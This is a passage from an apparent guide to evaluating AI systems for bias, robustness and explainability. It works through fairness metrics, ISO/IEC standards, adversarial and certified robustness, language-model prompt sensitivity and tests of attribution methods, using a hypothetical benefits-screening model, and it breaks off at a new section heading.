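| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | 400 / 7,200 = 5.6% | 200 / 1,600 = 12.5% |
| Equal recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 600 / 800 = 75% | 300 / 400 = 75% |
| Equal precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 300 / 500 = 60% |

The model passes two of these tests and fails the other two. The official can rely on a flag equally in both groups. But a person in group B who fills in the form correctly is more than twice as likely to have their payment delayed as a person in group A who also fills it in correctly. The false positive rates differ by 6.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7, so the difference isn't due to sampling error.

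The department can't fix this by asking for all four at once. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) notes that the usual fairness metrics can all hold at once only in rare circumstances. It sorts them into three families common in the research literature: independence (demographic parity), separation (equal error rates) and sufficiency (scores that predict equally well in each group). Equalized odds requires both equal recall and equal false positive rates, so the benefits model fails it.

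The names of these measures can mislead because many definitions assume that the "positive" outcome is desirable. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) defines demographic parity in terms of beneficial predictions, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) defines it in terms of acceptance rates. In the table, the positive outcome is a flag, which is undesirable. The choice of positive outcome can change the result for equal opportunity, the usual name for equal recall. If the positive outcome is a flag, the model passes, with 75% in both groups. If it is payment without a check, equal opportunity compares the share of correct claims that go through unchecked, which is 94.4% in group A and 87.5% in group B, and the model fails. Two assessors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on "equal opportunity" without making any arithmetic mistakes, so a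 bias report needs to state which outcome it counts as positive.

#### The four-fifths rule

US employers have long used a rule of thumb for hiring tests. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the test may have an adverse impact on that group. The benefits model passes this rule when payment without a check is treated as the favourable outcome, although it flags people in group B twice as often as people in group A. The rate of payment without a check is 75% in group B and 87.5% in group A, a ratio of 0.86.

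The rule is lenient here because most people get the favourable outcome. A model that flagged 1% of one group and 10% of another would have a ratio of 0.90 / 0.99 = 0.91 and pass more comfortably than the benefits model, despite a tenfold difference in flags. If testers compared flag rates instead, the benefits model's ratio would be 0.5. The four-fifths rule suits decisions that select a modest share of applicants, but it is a weak test for a system that singles out a few people for checks.

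The rule is also losing its official standing in the United States. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its regulations on 31 July 2026, according to the law firm NT Lakis, after the Justice Department concluded in June that they conflicted with employment discrimination law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, planned to rescind its own interpretive parts of the guidelines. National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date for final action, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The rule's arithmetic is easy to apply, which is partly why it is used in AI audits that have nothing to do with hiring.

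### The international documents on bias

ISO/IEC TR 24027 defines bias as any systematic difference in how a system treats objects, people or groups. By this definition, a model needs some bias, because it couldn't sort claims if it treated them all alike. The document uses "unfairness" only for harmful results and "unwanted bias" only for unintended differences. It groups the sources of bias into human thinking, data and engineering decisions. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counts 23 defined types.

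For measuring bias, TR 24027 has headings for equalized odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality (equal false positive rates), but none for equal precision. As a technical report, it informs testers but sets no pass mark. It also notes that removing one kind of bias can increase another. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) points out that one document can't fully cover such a broad subject, and that standards like this one often refer readers to the scientific literature.

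TS 12791, which ISO/IEC published in October 2024, sets out a procedure based on this vocabulary. The final draft, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), requires an organisation to identify the groups that unwanted bias could harm and to set measurable limits, such as a maximum false positive rate, before it evaluates the system. Testers then examine the data without running the model, for example to see whether missing entries are more common in one group. After that they run the model, and then the whole system around it, because the screens and the people who use them can add bias.

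The test mainly compares "functional correctness" between groups, which is close to repeating an accuracy test for each group. Results may differ between groups, but the organisation must then disclose the difference to the people concerned, explain it, and decide whether it is within the limits. The benefits department could therefore set a ceiling of 15% on false positive rates in every group, report 5.6% and 12.5%, and meet its own criterion. The same model would fail with a ceiling of 10%. The draft requires the organisation to justify the ceiling it chooses but doesn't specify one.

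One of its requirements is that testers try extreme inputs for each at-risk group, to find differences in robustness that could lead to bias. This overlaps with robustness testing, but a department that leaves such inputs entirely to its robustness team might get only one overall result and miss that smudged forms cause the most trouble in group B.

### What a bias test needs

To test for bias, testers need to know who belongs to which group. Developers often leave this information out of the training data, sometimes in the hope of preventing discrimination. The final draft of TS 12791 distinguishes between using the information for training and using it for testing. Developers can train a credit model without data on gender, while testers keep gender in a separate record so that they can compare results. Without such a record, the department could still report the benefits model's overall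 accuracy but couldn't fill in any row of the table above.

The test also needs enough cases in each group. Suppose an assessor has 100 claims from people over 65 in group B, of which 80 are correct, and the model wrongly flags 10 of those 80, or 12.5%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 5% to 20%, so the assessor can't tell whether these people fare worse than group A, whose rate is 5.6%. Fixed limits make the problem worse. In a group of 20 people, six flags give a four-fifths ratio of exactly 0.80, which passes, and a seventh lowers it to 0.74, which fails.

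Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that audits that compare a single figure with a fixed limit raise false alarms in small groups and miss real differences in large ones. The thesis proposes using a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones. It also calculates the smallest difference that can be detected in a group of a given size. The data can't show unfairness below that size of difference, so an assessor should then record no verdict, because a "pass" would wrongly suggest that there is evidence of fairness.

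Checking many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. If an assessor compares five groups on four metrics and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the comparisons are independent. TS 4213 describes corrections that make each test stricter. They reduce false alarms but also make it harder to detect real differences in the smallest groups, where detection was already hardest.

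The hardest requirement to meet is unskewed outcome labels. Suppose officials checked group A's claims lightly and recorded 400 incorrect ones as correct. The model learned from similar records and doesn't flag any of them. Group A actually has 1,200 incorrect claims, and the model finds 600. Its true recall there is 50%, compared with 75% in group B, but the test on official records shows 75% in both groups, so the model passes. The same mistake also exaggerates the difference in base rates, which are really 15% in group A and 20% in group B. This could lead the department to dismiss group B's higher flag rate as a result of that difference.

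Researchers call this label bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* adds biases to training data in controlled experiments and measures the effect on fairness metrics. A department has no clean copy of its records to compare with. It can create one by having officials check a random sample of claims from each group without seeing the model's score, but this is expensive. At a base rate of 10%, they would have to check about 4,000 claims to find 400 incorrect ones.

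Demographic parity is the only one of the four metrics that doesn't use outcome labels, so this problem doesn't affect it. But without labels, it can't show whether a difference in flag rates reflects a difference in errors.

### How the tests change for language models

Suppose the department adds a language model that writes a short summary of each flagged claim for the official. A claim can be summarized well or badly in many ways, so testers can't compare the output with a label. They have to grade each summary, usually against a list of requirements such as "states the declared income correctly", before they can count the good and bad ones.

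Human graders don't always agree. Suppose two graders each pass 85% of the summaries and give the same verdict on 90% of them. By chance, they would agree on 74.5% (0.85² + 0.15²). Cohen's kappa, which TS 4213 mentions as a measure of agreement on right answers, divides the graders' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. Much of the 90% agreement could therefore be due to chance, and differences of a few points between models could come from the graders.

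In 2025 and 2026 testers often gave this work to a second language model, called a judge, because it can grade thousands of answers cheaply. The judge's mistakes affect both accuracy and bias results. Suppose it passes 95% of good summaries and 20% of bad ones. If developers raise the true share of good summaries from 70% to 90%, the share it passes rises from 72.5% to 87.5%, so a 20-point improvement looks like 15 points. Now suppose it passes only 85% of the good summaries of group B's claims, perhaps because their letters are written in less standard English. If 80% of summaries are good in both groups, the judge passes 80% in group A and 72% in group B, a gap that comes entirely from its own errors.

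A bias test that uses a model as the judge is therefore valid only if the judge is equally accurate for each group. Testers can check this by having people grade a sample from every group and comparing their grades with the judge's. Model judges also tend to favor longer answers. They may give a different verdict when the order of two answers is reversed, so careful testers show each pair in both orders.

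Leakage is also harder to rule out. A language model's training data may include much of the public internet, along with published test questions and their answers, and outside testers usually can't search it. Testers can write new questions or keep a private set. For the department, unpublished claims from after the model's release would be a safer test than a well-known set of questions.

The final draft of TS 12791 has a single paragraph on bias in generative systems. It recommends published tests, short prompts with little context, and prompts that differ only in the group they mention.

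One published test is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some questions leave out the facts needed to answer, so the right answer is "can't tell", and a model that picks a person may be relying on a stereotype. Other versions supply the facts, which makes "can't tell" a wrong answer. The two versions should be used together, because a model that always answered "can't tell" would look unbiased on the first kind of question but get every question of the second kind wrong. Another test, Winogender, uses sentences that differ only in a pronoun to see whether a model links "he" or "she" to particular jobs.

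Testers can build the same kind of comparison from their own cases. Suppose the department wants a language model to recommend which claims officials should check. Testers take 500 claim letters and make two copies of each, one with a name common in group A and one with a name common in group B. The model recommends a check for both copies of 60 letters, neither copy of 420, only the group B copy of 16 and only the group A copy of four. It therefore recommends checks at similar rates, 15.2% for group B names and 12.8% for group A names, but the 20 letters with different results suggest that names affect its recommendations. If names had no effect, those letters should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The McNemar test uses the same arithmetic. Because language models can give different answers to identical prompts,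 testers should also run unchanged letters twice to learn how often the recommendation changes between identical runs.

A name-swapping test can be run without group records or correct answers, which avoids two of the main difficulties of testing for bias. But it measures only the effect of the name. Claimants in group B may also differ in their addresses, their writing or their use of paper forms, and the swap doesn't change these. A version of the benefits model that received no names or group labels would always pass, even if its false positive rates for the two groups were still 5.6% and 12.5%.

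## Tests of robustness

Swapping the name on a claim letter tests whether one harmless change alters a model's recommendation. Robustness tests apply the same idea to other changes in the input. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No test can cover every circumstance, so testers ask one of three narrower questions.

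| Question | Procedure | Metric | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model cope with ordinary noise? | Add realistic random errors to test cases | Drop in accuracy, or share of outputs that change | Errors of the tested kinds do little harm on average |
| Does it cope with distribution shift? | Test on cases from another place, period or source | Difference from the ordinary test score | Performance held up in the places or periods tested |
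| Does it withstand the worst small change? | Search for a damaging change, or prove that none exists | Robust accuracy | After a search, only that the search found few damaging changes. After a proof, that none exists for a known share of cases |

A model can withstand thousands of random changes to its input and still fail on one chosen by an attacker, so a report that calls a model robust needs to state which kind of robustness was tested. The frameworks often don't separate the kinds clearly. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 discusses distribution shift under robustness within the intended domain, although its definition of robustness outside that domain also covers data with a different distribution. Australia's *Statement 28* also includes response times under heavy load, which depend on the computers as well as the model.

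### Ordinary noise

TR 24029-1 sets out six steps for any robustness test. Testers state their goals and metrics, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide whether the model met the goals. If it didn't, they may return to an earlier step and add goals or change the metrics. That makes sense during development, but it also allows a team whose model fails on recall to switch the metric to accuracy and test again. The draft of Part 3 is stricter because testers must set and justify a threshold before the assessment.

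Testers could run the benefits model on the 10,000 test claims twice, once from clean forms and once from smudged copies. Suppose it decides 9,100 correctly from the clean forms and 8,900 from the copies. Accuracy drops from 91% to 89%, so the model passes if the department has set a limit of three points on the drop.

That drop in accuracy is a net figure. The smudges might turn 300 right decisions into wrong ones and 100 wrong decisions into right ones, which changes 4% of decisions but lowers accuracy by only two percentage points. Testers can instead count the outputs that change when they shouldn't. They don't need the correct answers for this, so the department could use newly arrived claims. But an unchanged output can still be wrong, and a model that never flagged anything would be perfectly stable. ISO/IEC therefore treats stability as a sign of robustness but not as the same property.

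### The worst small change

Random noise seldom hits a model's weakest point, but an opponent can search for it. Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that the model still decides correctly under every allowed change of size up to ε (epsilon). If f is the model, x a test input, y its right answer and δ a change of size ‖δ‖, then

robust accuracy(ε) = share of test cases for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

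Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when ε, the maximum size of the change allowed to an input, is 0. It can only fall or stay level as ε grows. For images, testers often define the size of a change as the largest change to any one colour value. An ε of 2/255 then lets an opponent move every value up or down by up to two of its 255 steps.

Nobody can try every allowed change, so testers usually attack the model. A program calculates which tiny adjustments to an input most increase the model's error, makes them, and repeats the process while keeping the total change within ε. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and the attack finds changes that make it misclassify 250 of those 900. Robust accuracy is then at most 65%. It may be much lower, because the attack may have missed such changes for the other 650. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*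 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

### Formal verification

A proof can give a lower limit on robustness. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a full standard from 2023, explains how to get such a proof. A tester describes the network as a mathematical function, states a requirement and runs a verification program, which returns a proof that the network meets the requirement, a counterexample or no conclusion.

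Many of these programs pass a range of inputs through the network at once and calculate outer limits for the output. Suppose a clerk can misread an income by up to £100, and the department flags scores above 0.5. If the calculated limits for a claim are 0.31 and 0.44, no such misreading can cause a flag. Limits of 0.31 and 0.53 are inconclusive, because the calculated range can be wider than the true one. The program can split the incomes into smaller ranges and get tighter limits for each, but the number of ranges can grow very quickly.

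The standard covers four properties:

- **Stability:** the output stays the same over a range of inputs.
- **Sensitivity:** the output varies by no more than a set amount.
- **Relevance:** the inputs with the most influence are the ones experts would expect.
- **Reachability:** a system that acts repeatedly, such as one that steers aircraft apart, cannot end up in a dangerous state.

Relevance is the least mathematical of these. Experts can disagree about whether a ranking of inputs is acceptable, and ISO/IEC suggests they could settle it by a vote. The draft of Part 3 has a statistical version in which testers get the ranking from explanation methods, which makes it a dependent test.

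Most proofs are local and cover a small range around one test case. Proofs for 100 claims give no guarantee for the next one. Global proofs cover every valid input, but testers first have to define which inputs are valid. This is easier for incomes and household sizes than for pixels.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems in which the verification program that later won the contest had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 small photographs, with ε at 2/255. The cases it proved plus the cases where it ran out of time give the highest possible robust accuracy.

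| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust and correct | Ran out of time | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

The standard network's share of cases proved robust is almost six points higher than the wide network's. But the wide network's possible range has both a lower minimum and a higher maximum, so it may be more robust and simply harder to verify. An assessor who compares only the proved figures is partly comparing how well the verification program works on each design.

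Size is still the main obstacle. The contest included an image network with 138 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, but some of its problems allowed changes to only one pixel. Its vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had two or three layers. Large language models have billions of parameters, so testers rely on samples and attacks.

A proof can also be wrong if the program that produced it has errors. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from the fourth-placed program, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. Because of rounding, a case very close to the boundary can also change sides with a different version of the software.

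### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues get guarantees for large networks without analysing their internal workings. In randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the original model on all of them and returns the most common answer. This majority vote is a new, smoothed model. A small change to the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority.

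Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. The smoothed model's answer cannot change within the radius

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 all on one rival, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so

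R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst model that would still give these probabilities. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an opponent moves the input a distance d, that model's share for the top answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. At a distance of 0.5, the share is Φ(0.28), or 61%, which is still a majority. At 0.64, it falls to 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

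Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.64 can change one value by about 163 steps, or 100 values by about 16 steps each.

Testers can only estimate p₁, so they use a cautious lower limit in the formula. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. If 90% of those copies gave the top answer, the radius would be 0.63. With the same percentage of 100 copies, it would be below 0.4.

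Guaranteeing robustness reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best smoothed model for a radius of 0.5 gave correct and guaranteed answers for 49% of images, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. Theorists have proved that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable for some kinds of data. Robust training can also affect some groups more than others.

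The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so a department that tested that model but deployed the original would have no guarantee. The method also suits image data better than benefit claims, because adding bell-curve noise to the number of children in a household produces impossible values, such as 2.3 children.

### Distribution shift and drift

Testers hold out whole sites, periods or sources to reveal the effects of distribution shift, which a random split of one data set can't show. The department could train its model on claims from nine offices and test it on the tenth, then repeat this with each office in turn. It could also train on older claims and test on the latest six months.

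Ladner and colleagues report that two networks in the contest problems, both trained on German road signs, correctly classified 96.5% and 95.3% of German test signs, 88.2% and 87.8% of Belgian signs, and 81.5% and 83.9% of Chinese signs. The network that did better on German signs did worse on Chinese ones, so anyone choosing by the German scores would have picked the worse one for use in China. Some of the drop may have another cause, because the foreign tests used only sign types that also appear in the German set, and these may be harder or easier than the rest.

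Accuracy can also change because the mix of cases changes. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech system designed for equal numbers of men and women but used by a group that is 80% male. The benefits model is right about 92.5% of claims in group A and 85% in group B, and group B makes 20% of claims. If group B made half of them, overall accuracy would fall from 91% to 88.75%, even though the model would treat every claim as before. Testers can separate the effect of the mix from changes in accuracy within each group by weighting the new cases to match the old mix.

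Held-out tests cover only shifts that have already happened somewhere. The draft of Part 3 requires organisations to keep collecting representative data after release and to check the model against its original thresholds, at a frequency that depends on the risk. If the model keeps learning, ISO/IEC requires tests on both the old and the new data, since an update can improve performance on one and worsen it on the other.

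The easiest warning signs to monitor are those that can be measured without knowing the correct answers. The benefits model flags 15% of claims. In a month with 1,000 claims, that figure would usually vary by chance only between 12.8% and 17.2%. After the simplified form halved the number of incorrect claims, the model would flag only 10.9%, and the department would notice the drop before an official had checked any claims.

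The flag rate can't show whether the change did any harm. Checks on flagged claims would reveal the fall in precision. To monitor recall, officials would also have to check a random sample of unflagged claims, 3.5% of which are incorrect in the test data. With 500 of these checks a month, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points. A rise to 7% would soon be obvious, but a rise to 4.5% could go unnoticed for months. Checking both groups matters most when the benefit rules change, because the right answers may then differ even though the forms and the flag rate look the same.

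### Language models

For language models, testers take questions with known answers, alter the wording without changing the meaning, and compare the scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) did this with six multiple-choice tests. Some changes altered single words by adding typing errors or extra spaces, or by leaving out minor words. Others added characters such as quotation marks and line breaks to the prompt, or paraphrased the question. The table gives the average drop in score, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind.

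| Model | Word-level errors | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models, both from 2025, handled padding well but were about as sensitive to word-level errors as the open models. Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average drop under three kinds of word-level error from 2.8 points to 2.4. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of the changed answers could be due to random variation between runs.

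The small paraphrase effects may be underestimates, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied the questions into a style that is easier for other models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing lowered scores significantly but left the ranking of models fairly stable. In *Brittlebench*, a single change of any kind altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. The two findings are compatible, because the 63% includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places.

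Each of these scores is an average over questions and covers one change at a time. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) also reports a worst-case score, which counts a problem as correct only if the model answers the original and every rephrasing correctly. This resembles robust accuracy, with a list of rephrasings in place of ε. On school mathematics problems, the open model Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording and 38.2% in the worst case. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one wording.

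The 38.2% is less alarming than it looks, because a model with an independent 5% chance of failing each version would get all 21 versions right only 34% of the time. Worst-case scores fall as testers add rephrasings, so they are comparable only when they come from the same list of rephrasings. Some rephrasings may also be faulty. In one example from Thakur and colleagues, Phi-4 replied that a rewritten problem lacked enough information, and the printed part of the rewrite contains none of the measurements. A language model had approved each rewrite, and the team did not compare its judgements with people's. When they used other models to write and approve the rephrasings and grade the answers, the average share of problems that a model got right at first but wrong after rephrasing fell from 46% to as low as 34%.

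### What the allowed changes leave out

Every robustness result depends on which changes the testers allowed. A proof that misreading an amount by £100 can't alter a decision doesn't cover a claimant who leaves out a bank account. If the benefits model uses paper forms as a shortcut, it can pass every test that doesn't change whether a claim is on paper.

A wide range causes the opposite problem. Suppose the benefit has a savings limit of £5,000 and testers let savings vary by £20. A claimant with £4,990 qualifies and one with £5,010 doesn't, so the right answer changes within the allowed range. A model that applied the rule correctly would change its answer and fail the test, while one that ignored savings could pass.

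The result of a robustness test is also usually one average over all users. In the basic statistical method in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, testers compare performance on two whole data sets and accept a small enough drop. The draft of Part 3 requires a check against a threshold in each part of the domain, but it doesn't require testers to divide the domain by groups of people.

In the smudged-form test, the model made 200 extra errors. Its overall accuracy fell by two points, and it still passed. If all 200 errors were in group B, accuracy for that group fell from 85% to 75%, while accuracy for group A stayed at 92.5%. The robustness team would report the two-point drop, and the bias team, which tested clean forms, would report 85% for group B, so neither report would include the 75%.

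## Tests of explainability

Testers can check accuracy, bias and robustness by comparing a model's decisions with the right answers or with one another. Explanations are harder to check because nobody has a list of correct ones. If the explanation for a flagged claim is that the claimant used a paper form, the department can't look up whether that is true. It has to rely on indirect tests, and which test it chooses depends on the model and on who needs the explanation.

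### What counts as an explanation

Some models need no separate explanation. If the department screened claims with a short points table, an official could work out any score by hand. In the draft of TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) calls this intrinsic interpretability, meaning that a model's structure or content shows its decision criteria in a form people can understand. Few people can make sense of a model with millions of parameters, even if they can look inside it. For a model like that, the department needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate program produces by analysing the finished model.

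A readable model also needs testing. Testers can give officials the points table and some claims, and count how often the officials reach the same result as the model. A table with 200 lines would probably fail this test, even though officials can see every line.

A simpler model can be as accurate as a more complex one. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) covers models that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. A model built on named features, such as the question's difficulty, matched deep neural networks on the paper's benchmarks. The model still needed post-hoc explanations, but its developers could calculate them exactly.

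An explanation can be global, describing how a model usually decides, or local, describing a single decision. For example, household size might hardly matter for most benefit claims but be the main reason a model flagged one of them. A claimant contesting that flag needs the local explanation, and the global one could mislead them.

Transparency is separate from explainability. ISO/IEC defines it as giving the relevant people appropriate information about a system, such as its data sources and limitations. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* similarly distinguishes explanations of a particular decision from explanations of how an organisation designed and governs a system, which the organisation could write without running the model.

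Frameworks often test transparency and explainability together. The UK's cross-government framework lists them as separate attributes but covers both in one module. Teams check transparency by looking at audit trails and documents. For explainability, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* suggests software tools, expert review and checks of whether users understand. Australia's *Statement 27* has one criterion for both. Singapore's framework separates them, but under one of its transparency checks, companies are asked to tell people which factors led to a decision. AI Verify accepts correspondence as evidence for this check, so a company could pass with a letter that named the wrong factors.

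### How attribution methods work

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one decision by fitting a simple model to the original model's scores for similar cases. To explain why a benefits model flagged a claim, LIME makes many copies of the claim with slightly different details, such as income or household size, and records the benefits model's score for each. It then finds a weighted sum of a few features that approximates those scores, and the features with the largest weights are the explanation. The sum may be a poor guide to how the benefits model scores very different claims.

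Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this claim's score and the average score. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the share of feature j as

φ(j) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

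F is the set of all features, and S is any subset of F that leaves out j. |S| and |F| are the numbers of features in those sets, and v(S) is the model's average score when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. The second bracket is the change in the average score when j becomes known in addition to S. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders.

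Suppose developers have corrected the benefits model's scores, so that the average score is 0.12, the same as the base rate. One claim scores 0.60. It came on paper (feature 1) and from a large household (feature 2). With only the paper form known, the score is 0.30, and with only the household size known, it is 0.20. Two features can become known in two orders:

| Order | Change from paper form | Change from household size |
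|---|---|---|
| Paper form first | 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Household size first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The shares add up to 0.48, the rise from 0.12 to 0.60. Shapley values always add up to the total change in v. Features that always contribute equally get equal shares, and a feature that never changes v gets none. With 20 features there are over a million sets, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the values. They can calculate them exactly for some models, including decision trees.

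The formula doesn't define what it means for a feature to be unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the choice of definition as often the most consequential one in the method. A program can fill in the unknown feature with values from claims in general, or only with values from claims that share the known features. The two approaches give the same result only if the features are independent.

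The difference matters for bias testing. A simpler model might use only the form, giving paper claims 0.40 and online claims 0.05. A fifth of all claims are on paper, so the average is again 0.12. Among large households, 60% of claims are on paper, and the average score is 0.26. For a paper claim from a large household, the first approach gives the form all 0.28 of the credit. The second gives the form 0.21 and household size 0.07, although the model never uses household size. Both sets of Shapley values are correct. If household size were group membership, a reviewer using the first approach would report that the group had no influence, while one using the second would report that it had some.

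Different methods disagree even more. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Mathematicians have also proved that no attribution method can have every property users might reasonably want.

### Removing the features an explanation names

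The most common test of faithfulness removes the features that the explanation credits most and measures how much the score changes. In the worked case, removing the paper form lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.20, and removing household size lowers it to 0.30. The form has the larger effect, which matches their order in the Shapley values. But the two drops add up to 0.70, more than the 0.48 that the attribution divided, because each feature adds more when the other is present. The test can therefore support the order of the features without confirming the size of their shares.

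The deletion test for images removes pixels one by one, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and plots the model's score. If the ranking is faithful, the score should drop quickly. The insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the pixels back in the same order. Researchers still use both tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores explanations of 1,000 images by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

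A tester can't just remove a pixel or an income, however, because the model needs some value in its place. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using black, the average colour, random noise and other values as replacements. The ranking of the methods in the deletion test changed greatly depending on the replacement.

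Picard and colleagues prove that two tests can rank explanations differently even for a linear model, the simplest kind. Take a model whose score is 2a + b, and an input with a = 1 and b = 5. Replacing a with zero lowers the score by 2, and replacing b with zero lowers it by 5, so b seems more important. If testers instead add the same amount of noise to each, the change in a has twice the effect, so a seems more important. An explanation that ranks b above a would therefore do better than one with the opposite ranking when testers replace values with zero, but worse when they add noise.

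Some replacements also produce inputs that would never occur in practice. A claim from a household of zero people is impossible, and the score may drop because the claim is strange. Picard and colleagues found that the usual replacements either left information in the image or made it unlike real ones. Their own replacement, which they generate separately for each model, improves this trade-off. The ranking in the insertion test was more stable, but most of the score came from unrealistic images. A supplier could pick whichever replacement favours its explanations, so a faithfulness score means little unless the report states what replaced the missing features.

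Testers can avoid replacements by training a model on artificial data in which they know which features decide the answer. They then check whether the explanation identifies those features. The test assumes that the model learned the intended rule and not a shortcut.

### Similar inputs and scrambled weights

A stability test compares explanations of nearly identical inputs. Suppose two claims differ by £5 of income and both score 0.60, but one explanation ranks the paper form first and the other ranks household size first. An official would have reason to doubt both explanations. Testers can measure stability by the rank correlation between each pair's explanations, averaged over many pairs of claims.

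They should also explain the same claim twice, because LIME creates its similar copies by sampling and two runs can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns of several such sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Deliberate changes can do more damage. Sarpong and Commey cite attacks that can produce almost any attribution with a negligible change in the prediction.

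Stability does not show that explanations are faithful, just as it does not show that a system is accurate, because a program that attributed every flag to income would pass a stability test. Explanations of two similar claims should also differ if one is just above the savings limit and the other is just below it.

The weight-scrambling test can reveal explanations that have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned weights of image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and produced a new explanation at each step. Scrambling all the weights erases what the network learned, so an explanation that still highlights the bird in a photo in the same way can't be describing that learning.

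Gradients and GradCAM passed because their explanations changed when the network was randomized. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their explanations stayed the same however much of the network was random. Their pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. With Integrated Gradients, the attributions changed sign so often after several layers were scrambled that their rank correlation with the originals was near zero. People judging by eye could easily have missed this change because the bird's shape remained visible.

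In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp's saliency maps still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

These results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the scrambling test on images of several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided BackProp passed. A method may therefore fail because the test images were too simple to separate a trained network from a random one. Passing is also weak evidence that a method's explanations are correct, because they can change with the model's parameters and still be wrong.

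### Whether explanations help people

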